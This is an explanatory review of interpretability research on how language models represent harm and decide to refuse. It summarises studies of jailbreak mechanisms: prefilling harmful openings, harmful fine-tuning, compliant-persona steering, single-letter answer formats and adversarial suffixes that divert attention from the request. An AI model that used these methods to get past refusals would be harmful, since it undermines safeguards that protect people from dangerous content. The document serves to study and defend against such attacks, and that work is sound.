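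The separation may also explain why fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of unsafe request makes it less safe in other areas. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest that fine-tuning may mostly change the refusal representation, which all the kinds share, but they leave this conjecture for later work.

They also built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster it falls into at its last token. It needs no second language model because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on prompts that had already succeeded as jailbreaks, and Latent Guard was comparable or better across methods. The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where Latent Guard identified 75 percent and Llama Guard 3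 17.8 percent.

All of those persuasion prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The researchers therefore also tested Latent Guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and it did particularly well. It still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. For those, the representation at the end of the request was closer to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful ones.

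A detector like this would be most useful to a company that hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the detector out.

### From particular harms to a general signal

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a specific harm to a general signal for refusal. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make," these activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, combined with features for user-assistant conversations, activate general harmful-request features. These promote "I," the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

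The researchers found further support for their view that fine-tuning builds the general features out of specific ones from pretraining. When they trained their feature dictionary on pretraining data alone, it contained very few refusal features. This evidence is indirect because the model itself had already been fine-tuned.

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace ran a more direct test on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They derived directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints and used some of them to steer the finished model. Directions from late pretraining changed its refusal rate only modestly, while directions from any checkpoint after fine-tuning had begun had a much stronger effect. The largest single change in the directions also came at the start of fine-tuning. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the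 concepts of harm and fine-tuning makes refusal sensitive to them.

The boundary between a model's representations of harm and refusal is less clear. In Haiku, harmful-request features often activate on the line breaks after the request, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the refusal directions in earlier studies may represent harm in general. They add that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in those studies, which would mean researchers have to intervene earlier in its computation to stop it from refusing. The Qwen and Llama models that Zhao and colleagues studied may also just be organized differently from Haiku.

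*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* approaches the problem from the other end, by asking which early features would increase refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The method measures how far the activation at the last template token extends along the refusal direction $r$ in layer 15. It then computes the gradient of that number with respect to the activations in layer 5, which gives the change in layer 5 that would raise refusal fastest. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, its score is

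$$s_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \nabla_{x_i^{(5)}}\big(x_{\text{last}}^{(15)} \cdot r\big),$$

with the sum running over the tokens of the prompt.

The study used three harmless prompts that Gemma normally answers, and the highest-scoring features depended on the topic. They included sexual content and domination for a prompt about a strategy for hugging someone, infectious disease for one about an experiment on a new bacterium, and scams for one about getting a client to pay for a service. The lowest-scoring features for the hugging prompt included greetings and farewells. Adding a high-scoring feature to the prompt's activations made the model refuse. With the infectious disease feature, for example, it objected to working with a potentially dangerous pathogen.

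Because Gemma had answered all three prompts, these results show which features can lead to a refusal, but not which ones do so in ordinary use. The prompts were handwritten to be near the border of refusal, and layer 5 was chosen arbitrarily. The gradients and the change from answering to refusing are better evidence than the wording of the refusals, which the model may invent afterward, as in the teddy bear example.

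Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same link on requests that models do refuse. They looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm, and found seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama-3.1 8B that appeared in every category. Suppressing these common features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a category, even for requests in that category. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features did very little. The researchers think the common features control refusal directly, while the specific ones represent subjects such as violence or drugs and affect refusal through the common ones.

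They then suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features downstream.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of starting with "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

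This is the most direct evidence here that recognizing harm causes refusal, because the experiment changed the harm features and measured the effect on refusal. About half of the refusal signal remained, so these features are probably not its only source.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this structure as a possible funnel, in which many detectors for specific harms feed a few general notions of harm, which trigger one or more standard refusals. They leave open whether the funnel's narrowest point is a single yes-or-no choice or a space in which refusing a politically charged request differs from refusing to help with a weapon. They also ask whether jailbreaks could be classified by which level of the funnel they block.

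The evidence so far suggests that models use many dimensions to represent different kinds of harm. In Olmo, the directions for the seven kinds of harm never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from the others. Refusal itself seems to use far fewer dimensions, though probably more than one. Every direction that Joad and colleagues added to Gemma made it refuse more, but the reasons it gave varied. The counts of shared features from Yeo and colleagues are weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because the search started from features that resembled the refusal direction and would have missed very different ones.

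### Inputs other than harm

Adding harmfulness when steering Olmo sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, while subtracting it reduced refusals only modestly from a baseline of 31 percent. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harm is only one input to refusal.

Haiku also declines to answer when it lacks knowledge, but it does this by default, whereas a safety refusal has to be triggered. Features for being unable to answer are active at the start of any conversation with a user, and recognizing a familiar subject suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it responds with an apology. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model gave a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

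The model's persona also affects whether it refuses. Developers train a model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant, and a prompt or an intervention can move it toward a different one. In June 2026, researchers added a direction for a compliant persona to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97 percent to 2 percent. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers restored some refusals, but adding it in early layers did not. Removing the persona direction from a range of late layers brought refusal back to normal, while removing a random direction did not.

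The persona therefore seems to act after the model has computed a refusal signal but before it writes the answer. If so, it could block the signal whatever the request was about, which would make the mechanism content-agnostic. However, the direction for a compliant persona may partly represent compliance itself. A better control than a random direction would be the direction for a persona that differs from the assistant in some other way, such as being gloomy or formal.

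*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a more general direction, which measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona. Programming and how-to questions keep the model near that persona, while emotional disclosures and requests that the model reflect on its own workings tend to move it away. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Assistant axis*, describes a test on 1,100 jailbreak attempts, across 44 categories of harm, that told the model to play a character that would comply. Steering models toward the assistant persona made harmful answers significantly less common, and the models instead refused or discussed the subject safely.

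Activation capping is a gentler intervention that changes activations only when they leave their normal range along the axis. On the same 1,100 prompts, it reduced harmful answers from 83 to 41 percent in Qwen3 32B and from 65 to 33 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. About half of the successful attacks still worked, so keeping the model in character is not enough to stop them. Refusal rates can also miss part of a persona's effect, because a model can answer safely without refusing.

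### Danger or vocabulary?

Harmful requests use different words from harmless ones, and often different kinds of sentences, so a direction in a model's activations that separates the two groups could be tracking these differences rather than harm. If so, much of the evidence for content-specific judgment would show only that the model is good at detecting certain words.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but only 0 to 43 percent accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy.

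Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labeled 63 to 92 percent of the rewritten prompts harmful. When the researchers changed the phrasing as well, the probes correctly labeled 83 to 100 percent of the prompts harmless. The probes also labeled as harmful 40 to 80 percent of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

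These are failures of the probes, and a model can represent danger even if a probe has learned something easier. A classifier trained on two datasets that differ in style can use style to tell them apart. But the harmfulness direction is also a difference between two sets of prompts, so it could have the same flaw. The reply inversion task does not rule this out, because adding a direction for weapon-related vocabulary to the cake request might also make the model answer that the request could cause harm.

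Models often refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Zhao and colleagues studied these mistakes, and their results are better evidence against the idea that models recognize harm from vocabulary alone. If the model's representation at the end of a request encoded only alarming words, the refused harmless requests should have been closer to the harmful cluster, but they were closer to the harmless one. The strength of this evidence depends on how alarming the refused requests sounded.

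*The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a forum post, argues that harm may not lie along any single direction. It reports a test of nine models on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful and a harmless topic, such as making a bomb and making a candle, with each topic written both as a request for a tutorial and as a statement. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for content. In 77 percent of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

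The design is good, but the direction came from pairs of phrases like "I can't" and "Of course," not from harmful and harmless requests, so the result is little evidence about the directions that Arditi, Zhao and their colleagues used. The post also reports a second direction, the first principal component of the differences between harmful and harmless requests with the same grammar, and grammar still dominated. The first principal component is the line along which the differences vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is the quantity that Zhao and colleagues use. If the analysis did this, it removed whatever the harmful requests had in common.

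The clearest controls come from Olmo, because Maruyama and Pace could test the model before it had learned anything. They measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Even near the start of training, their directions scored around 0.9, so the words alone must have been enough to separate the prompts. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. When they matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones in structure, scores were close to chance in the untrained model and mostly rose during training.

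That rise is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, since the vocabulary was available from the beginning. Olmo apparently learned something about harm during training, though ordinary test sets would not have revealed it because they can be solved with easier cues. This knowledge could still be fairly shallow, such as which objects tend to be dangerous.

Claude's refusals suggest that one model can recognize harm both shallowly and more deeply. Haiku refuses to write the bleach and ammonia advertisement, which a list of forbidden words cannot explain. But in a follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, researchers examined another refusal of a bomb request and found no features for *making* a bomb. The features for the word "bomb" mostly fed directly into the harmful-request features.

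To determine what a harmfulness direction tracks, researchers would need to vary danger and vocabulary independently. One set of requests would sound dangerous but be harmless, and another would be dangerous but contain no alarming words. All the requests should share the same grammar and come from topics that weren't used to find the direction. Researchers should also run the test on an untrained copy of the model and a simple word counter, to show how much of the score could come from the text alone.

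Researchers should also compare the causal effects of the harmfulness direction with those of a direction for alarming vocabulary. They could derive the vocabulary direction by comparing harmless requests with and without alarming words, then subtract each direction, at equal strength, from the model's activations for the request about bleach and ammonia. If the harmfulness direction tracks danger, subtracting it should make the model say that the mixture could not cause harm, while subtracting the vocabulary direction should leave the answer unchanged.

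## Refusal decided at the first tokens

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Whether it refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its response, and chat models use very few opening phrases when they refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

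Qi and colleagues then tested whether an opening like this is enough to make a model safe. They used the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training. They fixed the first words of each answer and let the models write the rest, and GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful.

| Fixed opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
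| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions gave harmful answers to 0 and 2.1 percent of the instructions without any fixed opening, so the base models were about as safe when given the longest opening. Models learn in pretraining that text beginning as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model do well on ordinary tests by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

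The continuation is content-agnostic, since the same few words worked on instructions from 11 categories of harm. The choice of opening may still depend on content, because a shallowly aligned model has to determine which requests should get "I cannot," and it could do so carefully. But it has no later check if the opening goes wrong.

### Measuring the depth of safety training

To see whether safety training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<k}$, the divergence at position $k$ is

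$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability a model gives to the next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "I" and "Sure." If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. If the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26 in one model and the reverse in the other, it is about 0.5.

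Qi and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same harmful answers. The divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report that for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

Some of this decline is probably unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did. Over the course of an answer, the count fell from about 45 to 35 for harmful prompts and from about 30 to 25 for ordinary ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. Chat training may change the start of an answer more than the rest, whatever the request.

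Tests of behavior are stronger evidence that refusal is decided at the first tokens. Prefilling means fixing the first words of a model's answer before it generates the rest, which anyone who runs an open model can do. When Qi and colleagues prefilled chat models with the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent as they fixed more tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens more than later ones. After six training steps on 100 such examples, Llama-2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

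Bach and colleagues tested whether changing the predictions at later tokens could prevent harmful answers. They fixed the first four tokens of an answer and lowered the score of every token that the base model favored as the chat model wrote the rest. Harmful answers fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent through changes to later tokens alone. However, the intervention raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, far more than safety training had produced anywhere in the answer.

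### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow models fail to recover from a harmful opening because their training data almost never includes one. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it has almost no chance to learn to recover from a harmful opening. They propose training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

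Data on which of two answers people prefer may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features distinguishing the preferred answer are often concentrated in its early tokens.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the pattern mathematically for training that minimizes expected harm while keeping the model close to its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens:

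$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big].$$

Young proves that position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm, which determines how training changes the weights $\theta$:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance measures whether tokens that training could make more likely also lead to more harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

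If a model's answers are always harmless after "I" and always harmful after "Sure," the first token determines whether the answer is harmful, so $h_t$ never changes after it and the whole training signal falls on that token. Young calls the point after which the harm is determined the *harm horizon*. But if the model went on to refuse in 30 percent of the answers that began with "Sure," some later tokens would still affect the expected harm, and training would act on them too.

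Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well the optimization works, but this goes further than the proof. All positions share the same weights, so a change that training makes because of the first token can also alter what the model does at the fortieth. The training signal at later tokens is also exactly zero only if the early tokens completely determine the harm, although Young shows that it is weak whenever they nearly do.

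*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate written refusals. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict how it continues, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, so at $p = 0.98$ the signal is only 2% of its maximum.

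Their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama base models, $p$ rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at only around 0.5, which still leaves half of the maximum signal. The mechanism should therefore weaken training on later tokens without stopping it, which fits a divergence that falls to 0.5 rather than zero.

Bach and colleagues propose that later tokens also get a weaker signal because they depend on longer chains of earlier text. This is less convincing as an explanation of shallow safety, because it would apply equally to pretraining, where models learn to write long, coherent documents.

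The tendency to continue what has begun also applies later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. Protecting only the opening of an answer, or even its first hundred tokens, would still leave this weakness.

### Information gathered in the chat template

A chat model chooses the first word of its answer at the last token of the chat template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined where the information for that choice comes from in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and ran them through six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful instructions, many attention heads at the last template token attended less to the instruction and more to the template. In Llama-3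 8B, for example, one head attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless instruction, but to the template's word "assistant" when the instruction was harmful.

Leong and colleagues also patched activations, because a shift of attention does not show that the model uses the information it attends to. They ran a model on a harmful instruction and replaced the value vectors, which determine what a head copies, with those from a harmless one. They patched either the positions of the instruction or the template tokens after it, and measured the effect with a probe for compliance. Patching the template tokens in a small number of heads moved the model strongly toward compliance. Patching the instruction had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even as they patched more heads.

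The researchers then kept the template patched while the models wrote full answers. The models complied with harmful requests about as often as under three established jailbreak methods, or more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama-3 models, which resisted the other methods best. Leong and colleagues argue that safety training that looks stronger may depend more on this shortcut.

They call the pattern *template-anchored safety alignment* and regard it as a flaw, but the patching results alone don't show that it is one. By the middle layers, the template tokens hold a summary of the request. A model that assessed every request carefully could also store its conclusion there, and replacing that conclusion with one from a harmless request would mislead it too. The experiment shows where the model keeps the information it uses to decide, but provides little evidence about how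 good that information is.

Leong and colleagues used probes to track how Llama-3 8B represented harm across the template tokens during jailbreak attempts. When an attack failed, the harm signal at the last few template tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an ordinary harmful request. When an attack succeeded, the signal rose only slightly. An attack therefore only has to keep the signal from forming at these tokens, and the model does not reassess the request once it has started to answer.

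Leong and colleagues tried adding such an assessment. Probes from the middle layers at the template could also recognize harmful text in the answer, so they ran one of these probes as the model wrote. Whenever it detected harm, they added the harmfulness signal back into the activations to trigger a refusal. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Gemma 2 9B | With the check | Llama-3 8B | With the check |
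|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The models could evidently represent the harm in what they were writing, but without the intervention that representation did not stop them.

### What a fixed opening does inside the model

Prefilling fixes the opening of the model's response without changing the request or the template. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the request and template positions are the same with or without the prefill, and any representation of harm there remains. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) investigated why the model then fails to refuse. A short affirmative opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 100 to 15 percent in Microsoft's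 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

The representation of harm still has some influence. With a weaker opening, Qwen refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. A harm probe applied to the requests predicted which ones it would refuse with a score of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The stronger opening seems to outweigh this signal.

Kwon tested two ways of bringing refusal back in Qwen2.5 1.5B. One was attention knockout, which blocked attention to the fixed opening in every layer and head during roughly the first nine steps of generation. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

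The other was to restore the model's own refusing state. Kwon averaged the activations at layer 12 over the early part of the answer, once when the model refused normally and once under prefilling. Adding the difference to a prefilled run should move the model back toward refusing. Kwon computed this difference from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others.

| Intervention during a prefilled answer | Harmful requests refused |
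|---|---|
| None | 0–3% |
| Block attention to the opening, early tokens | 24% |
| Block attention to the opening, later tokens | 4% |
| Block attention to the opening, whole answer | 29% |
| Remove equal attention to other text, early tokens | 1% |
| Restore the refusing state, first token only | 13% |
| Restore the refusing state, first half of the answer | 74% |
| Restore the refusing state, whole answer | 78% |
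| Add a random vector of the same size | 0% |

Both methods worked early in the answer, and continuing them added little. Restoring the state at the first token alone brought back only 13 percent of refusals, though, so the window is longer than a single token. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) gave similar results, with 25 percent after the early knockout and 69 percent after restoring the state in the first half.

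The knockout probably understates the role of attention. The model computes its first new token at the last token of the fixed opening, so blocking attention from later positions cannot change that token. By the time the knockout takes effect, the model has already added one more token to the wrong kind of answer.

The 74 percent figure has a different weakness. Kwon took the refusing state from runs in which the model was already writing a refusal, so the added vector may partly encode that a refusal is under way. If it did only that, it should also have made the model refuse harmless requests, but under the same prefilling it raised those refusals only from 12 to 18 percent. The vector's effect must therefore also have depended on something the model had computed about the request.

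The most informative control used the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has had no safety training. Blocking early attention to the opening cut harmful content in its answers from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64. The 7B base model behaved the same way. The fixed opening therefore works mainly through the ordinary, content-agnostic process by which a model continues any text, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism. Safety training affects what happens when this process is interrupted. The chat model tends to fall back on a refusal, while the base model just gives a worse answer.

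These models are small, and the results already change somewhat with size. The 7B chat model still refused a quarter of harmful requests under prefilling. The knockout did not clearly increase refusals in that model, although it still reduced harmful content.

Prefilling would not affect a monitor that reads activations at the request, as Latent Guard does. But Kwon's probe, like those in *False Sense of Security*, did worse on unfamiliar prompts. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests like those it was trained on, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different wording.

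### A refusal that came one sentence late

In the prefilling experiments, someone else chose the harmful opening, but Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its own. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle and asked the model to solve it and explain how to make the result. Haiku refuses when asked directly, but Chen and Lindsey note in *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak* that it partly complied with the puzzle version.

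Haiku worked out the letters of the answer along separate paths and combined them only in its output. Until it wrote the word "bomb", nothing inside the model represented the request as being about a bomb, so nothing triggered a refusal. Once the word was in the output, later positions could attend to it and connect it with the request for instructions, but the model had already started to give them.

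Features for harmful requests became active during the answer, but other features promoted text that was grammatical and consistent with what came before. Haiku therefore finished its sentence, then began the next one by refusing to provide detailed instructions.

The late refusal is evidence against the simplest version of shallow alignment. If safety training had changed only the first few tokens of Haiku's answers, the model should have gone on giving instructions. It could still refuse several dozen tokens into an answer, but only at the end of a sentence, where the grammar allowed it to change course. Where a sentence ends doesn't depend on how dangerous the next words are, so the timing of the refusal here followed a content-agnostic rule, even though the refusal itself depended on recognizing harm. Lindsey and colleagues traced only this prompt in detail, and other jailbreaks may fail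 or succeed for other reasons.

### Answering with a single letter

A refusal needs at least a few words, so an instruction to answer with one letter leaves no room for it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They rewrote the questions to work without answer options and asked Llama-3.1 8B each one ten times. The model refused some of these questions in most runs. It almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, and it chose the correct letter about as often as for questions it had never refused.

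Llama refused less often in multiple-choice form mainly because of the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the options themselves. The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and usually answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They measured refusal by the probability that the answer would begin with "I," the first token of 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals and 1.7 percent of its other answers. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the question and the four options but no further instruction. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, and whether the instruction came from the developer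 or the user made no clear difference.

Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the two outcomes across layers by training a tuned lens, which estimates the model's output from a middle layer's activations. For open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11 to layer 25. With the letter instruction, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and that of a refusal never began to rise. The curves looked the same whether or not Llama usually refused the question in open form, so the instruction's effect did not depend on the question's content.

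Results for the refusal direction were similar. At layer 11, the activations for often-refused open questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

The researchers conclude that selecting a letter actively suppresses refusal. As causal evidence, they report that switching off the ten attention heads that most favored the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not. This recovery is small and hard to interpret, because the heads are in layers 24 to 31 and the activations were already close to those of harmless prompts at layer 11. The heads cannot have caused a difference that arose in earlier layers. They may simply make the letters more likely as the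 first token, so that switching them off leaves more probability for every other token, including "I". In Qwen3 8B, the instruction had the same effect on the output, but switching off the heads did not bring refusal back.

The layer-by-layer results show no sign that the model's response depends on how dangerous the question is. It should depend on this to some extent if the model treats the two formats differently because of how much information an answer can reveal. That could be a good reason to treat them differently, since choosing one of four letters conveys at most two bits of information, while an open answer could include a full explanation.

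A multiple-choice score on WMDP measures what a model knows, which helps check whether developers have removed hazardous knowledge, but it does not measure whether the model would share that knowledge when asked. Two models with the same score could refuse at completely different rates, and safety training that made a model refuse every open-ended question might not change its score. A low score can also make a model look safe when it only lacks knowledge and would readily help as far as it could.

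Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside results on open versions of the same questions. Testers could also include a version that shows the options without restricting the answer to a letter. Much of Llama's refusal remained in that version, so including it would show how much of the difference between multiple-choice and open results comes from the answer format alone.

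## How jailbreaks divert attention

When a chat model picks the first word of its answer, it can use only the information that attention heads have moved from the request to the last template token. Someone who can only write prompts cannot edit those heads, but can add text that competes with the request for their attention.

The competition comes from how a head computes its output. If $s_i$ is the match between the query and the key at position $i$, and $v_i$ is the value there, the output is

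$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights $a_i$ always add up to 1. Suppose the terms $e^{s_i}$ add up to 6 for the request and 4 for everything else, so the request gets 60 percent of the attention. If new text adds another 20 to the total, the request's share falls to 6/30, or 20 percent, although the request is unchanged. The content of the new text doesn't matter as long as its keys match the query. Long stretches of unrelated reasoning can also weaken the refusal signal.

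When a jailbreak diverts attention from a request, later tokens, including those of the answer, can still attend to the request and pass on some of its content. A model can therefore answer a request in detail even if the request had little influence on the decision to answer.

### The path from suffix to template

Adversarial suffixes are useful for studying how jailbreaks divert attention because the attack text is separate from the request. GCG, the standard algorithm for finding them, searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing, and the result usually looks like gibberish.

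Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active at the last token with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level of a harmless request. They then looked at the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attended to the instruction, but they attended to the adversarial suffix instead when it was present.

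In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They collected about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each aimed at a single harmful instruction, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. They call this percentage a suffix's universality.

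To find the path that the attacks depend on, they applied attention knockout to 1,000 successful prompts, blocking one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix in every layer. Blocking the template tokens consistently made the attacks fail, while blocking the tokens at the start of the answer did so only occasionally.

The suffix evidently does more than supply an opening like "Sure," for the answer. If the knockout worked only by removing that opening, fixing the opening in place should let the attacks succeed again. With the first word fixed, the knockout still made the attacks fail almost every time. With a longer affirmative opening fixed, it still stopped more than 60 percent of the attacks for most suffixes.

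They also ran the experiment in the other direction, with 300 pairs of prompts that shared an instruction but had different suffixes, one that failed and one that worked. They copied the output of the attention heads at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, and copying the first few tokens of the answer as well added only a little. The copied output contains everything the heads brought to the template, including whatever was left of the request, so this experiment cannot show that the suffix was responsible, and the knockout is better evidence for that.

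### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the information at the template comes from the suffix. In each layer, the attention output $y$ at the last template token is a sum of contributions $y_i$ from that token and the ones before it, added up over all heads. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big) \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

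Suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 0)$, the instruction contributes $(1, 1)$, and all other tokens contribute nothing. The total is $(4, 1)$, with a squared length of 17. The suffix's score is $(3 \times 4 + 0 \times 1)/17 = 12/17$, or about 0.71, and the instruction's is $(1 \times 4 + 1 \times 1)/17 = 5/17$, or about 0.29.

The scores always add up to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. If the instruction had contributed $(-1, 1)$ instead, the total would be $(2, 1)$, and the scores would be 6/5 for the suffix and −1/5 for the instruction. The negative score would mean that the instruction's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the total. The score does not depend on what the output means, so a suffix could have by far the largest score while contributing nothing that affects refusal.

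The researchers compared 100 optimized suffixes with five other kinds of added text, on 30 harmful instructions. The other kinds were random characters or words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, demands to begin the response with something harmless like a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. The optimized suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others, averaged over the upper half of the layers. They were also unusually dominant after harmless instructions, so the effect does not require a harmful request.

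Among the optimized suffixes, those that worked on more instructions tended to be more dominant. In a sample of 350, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20, and the most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation was 0.62. The trend remained when the analysis included only prompts that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a side effect of a successful attack.

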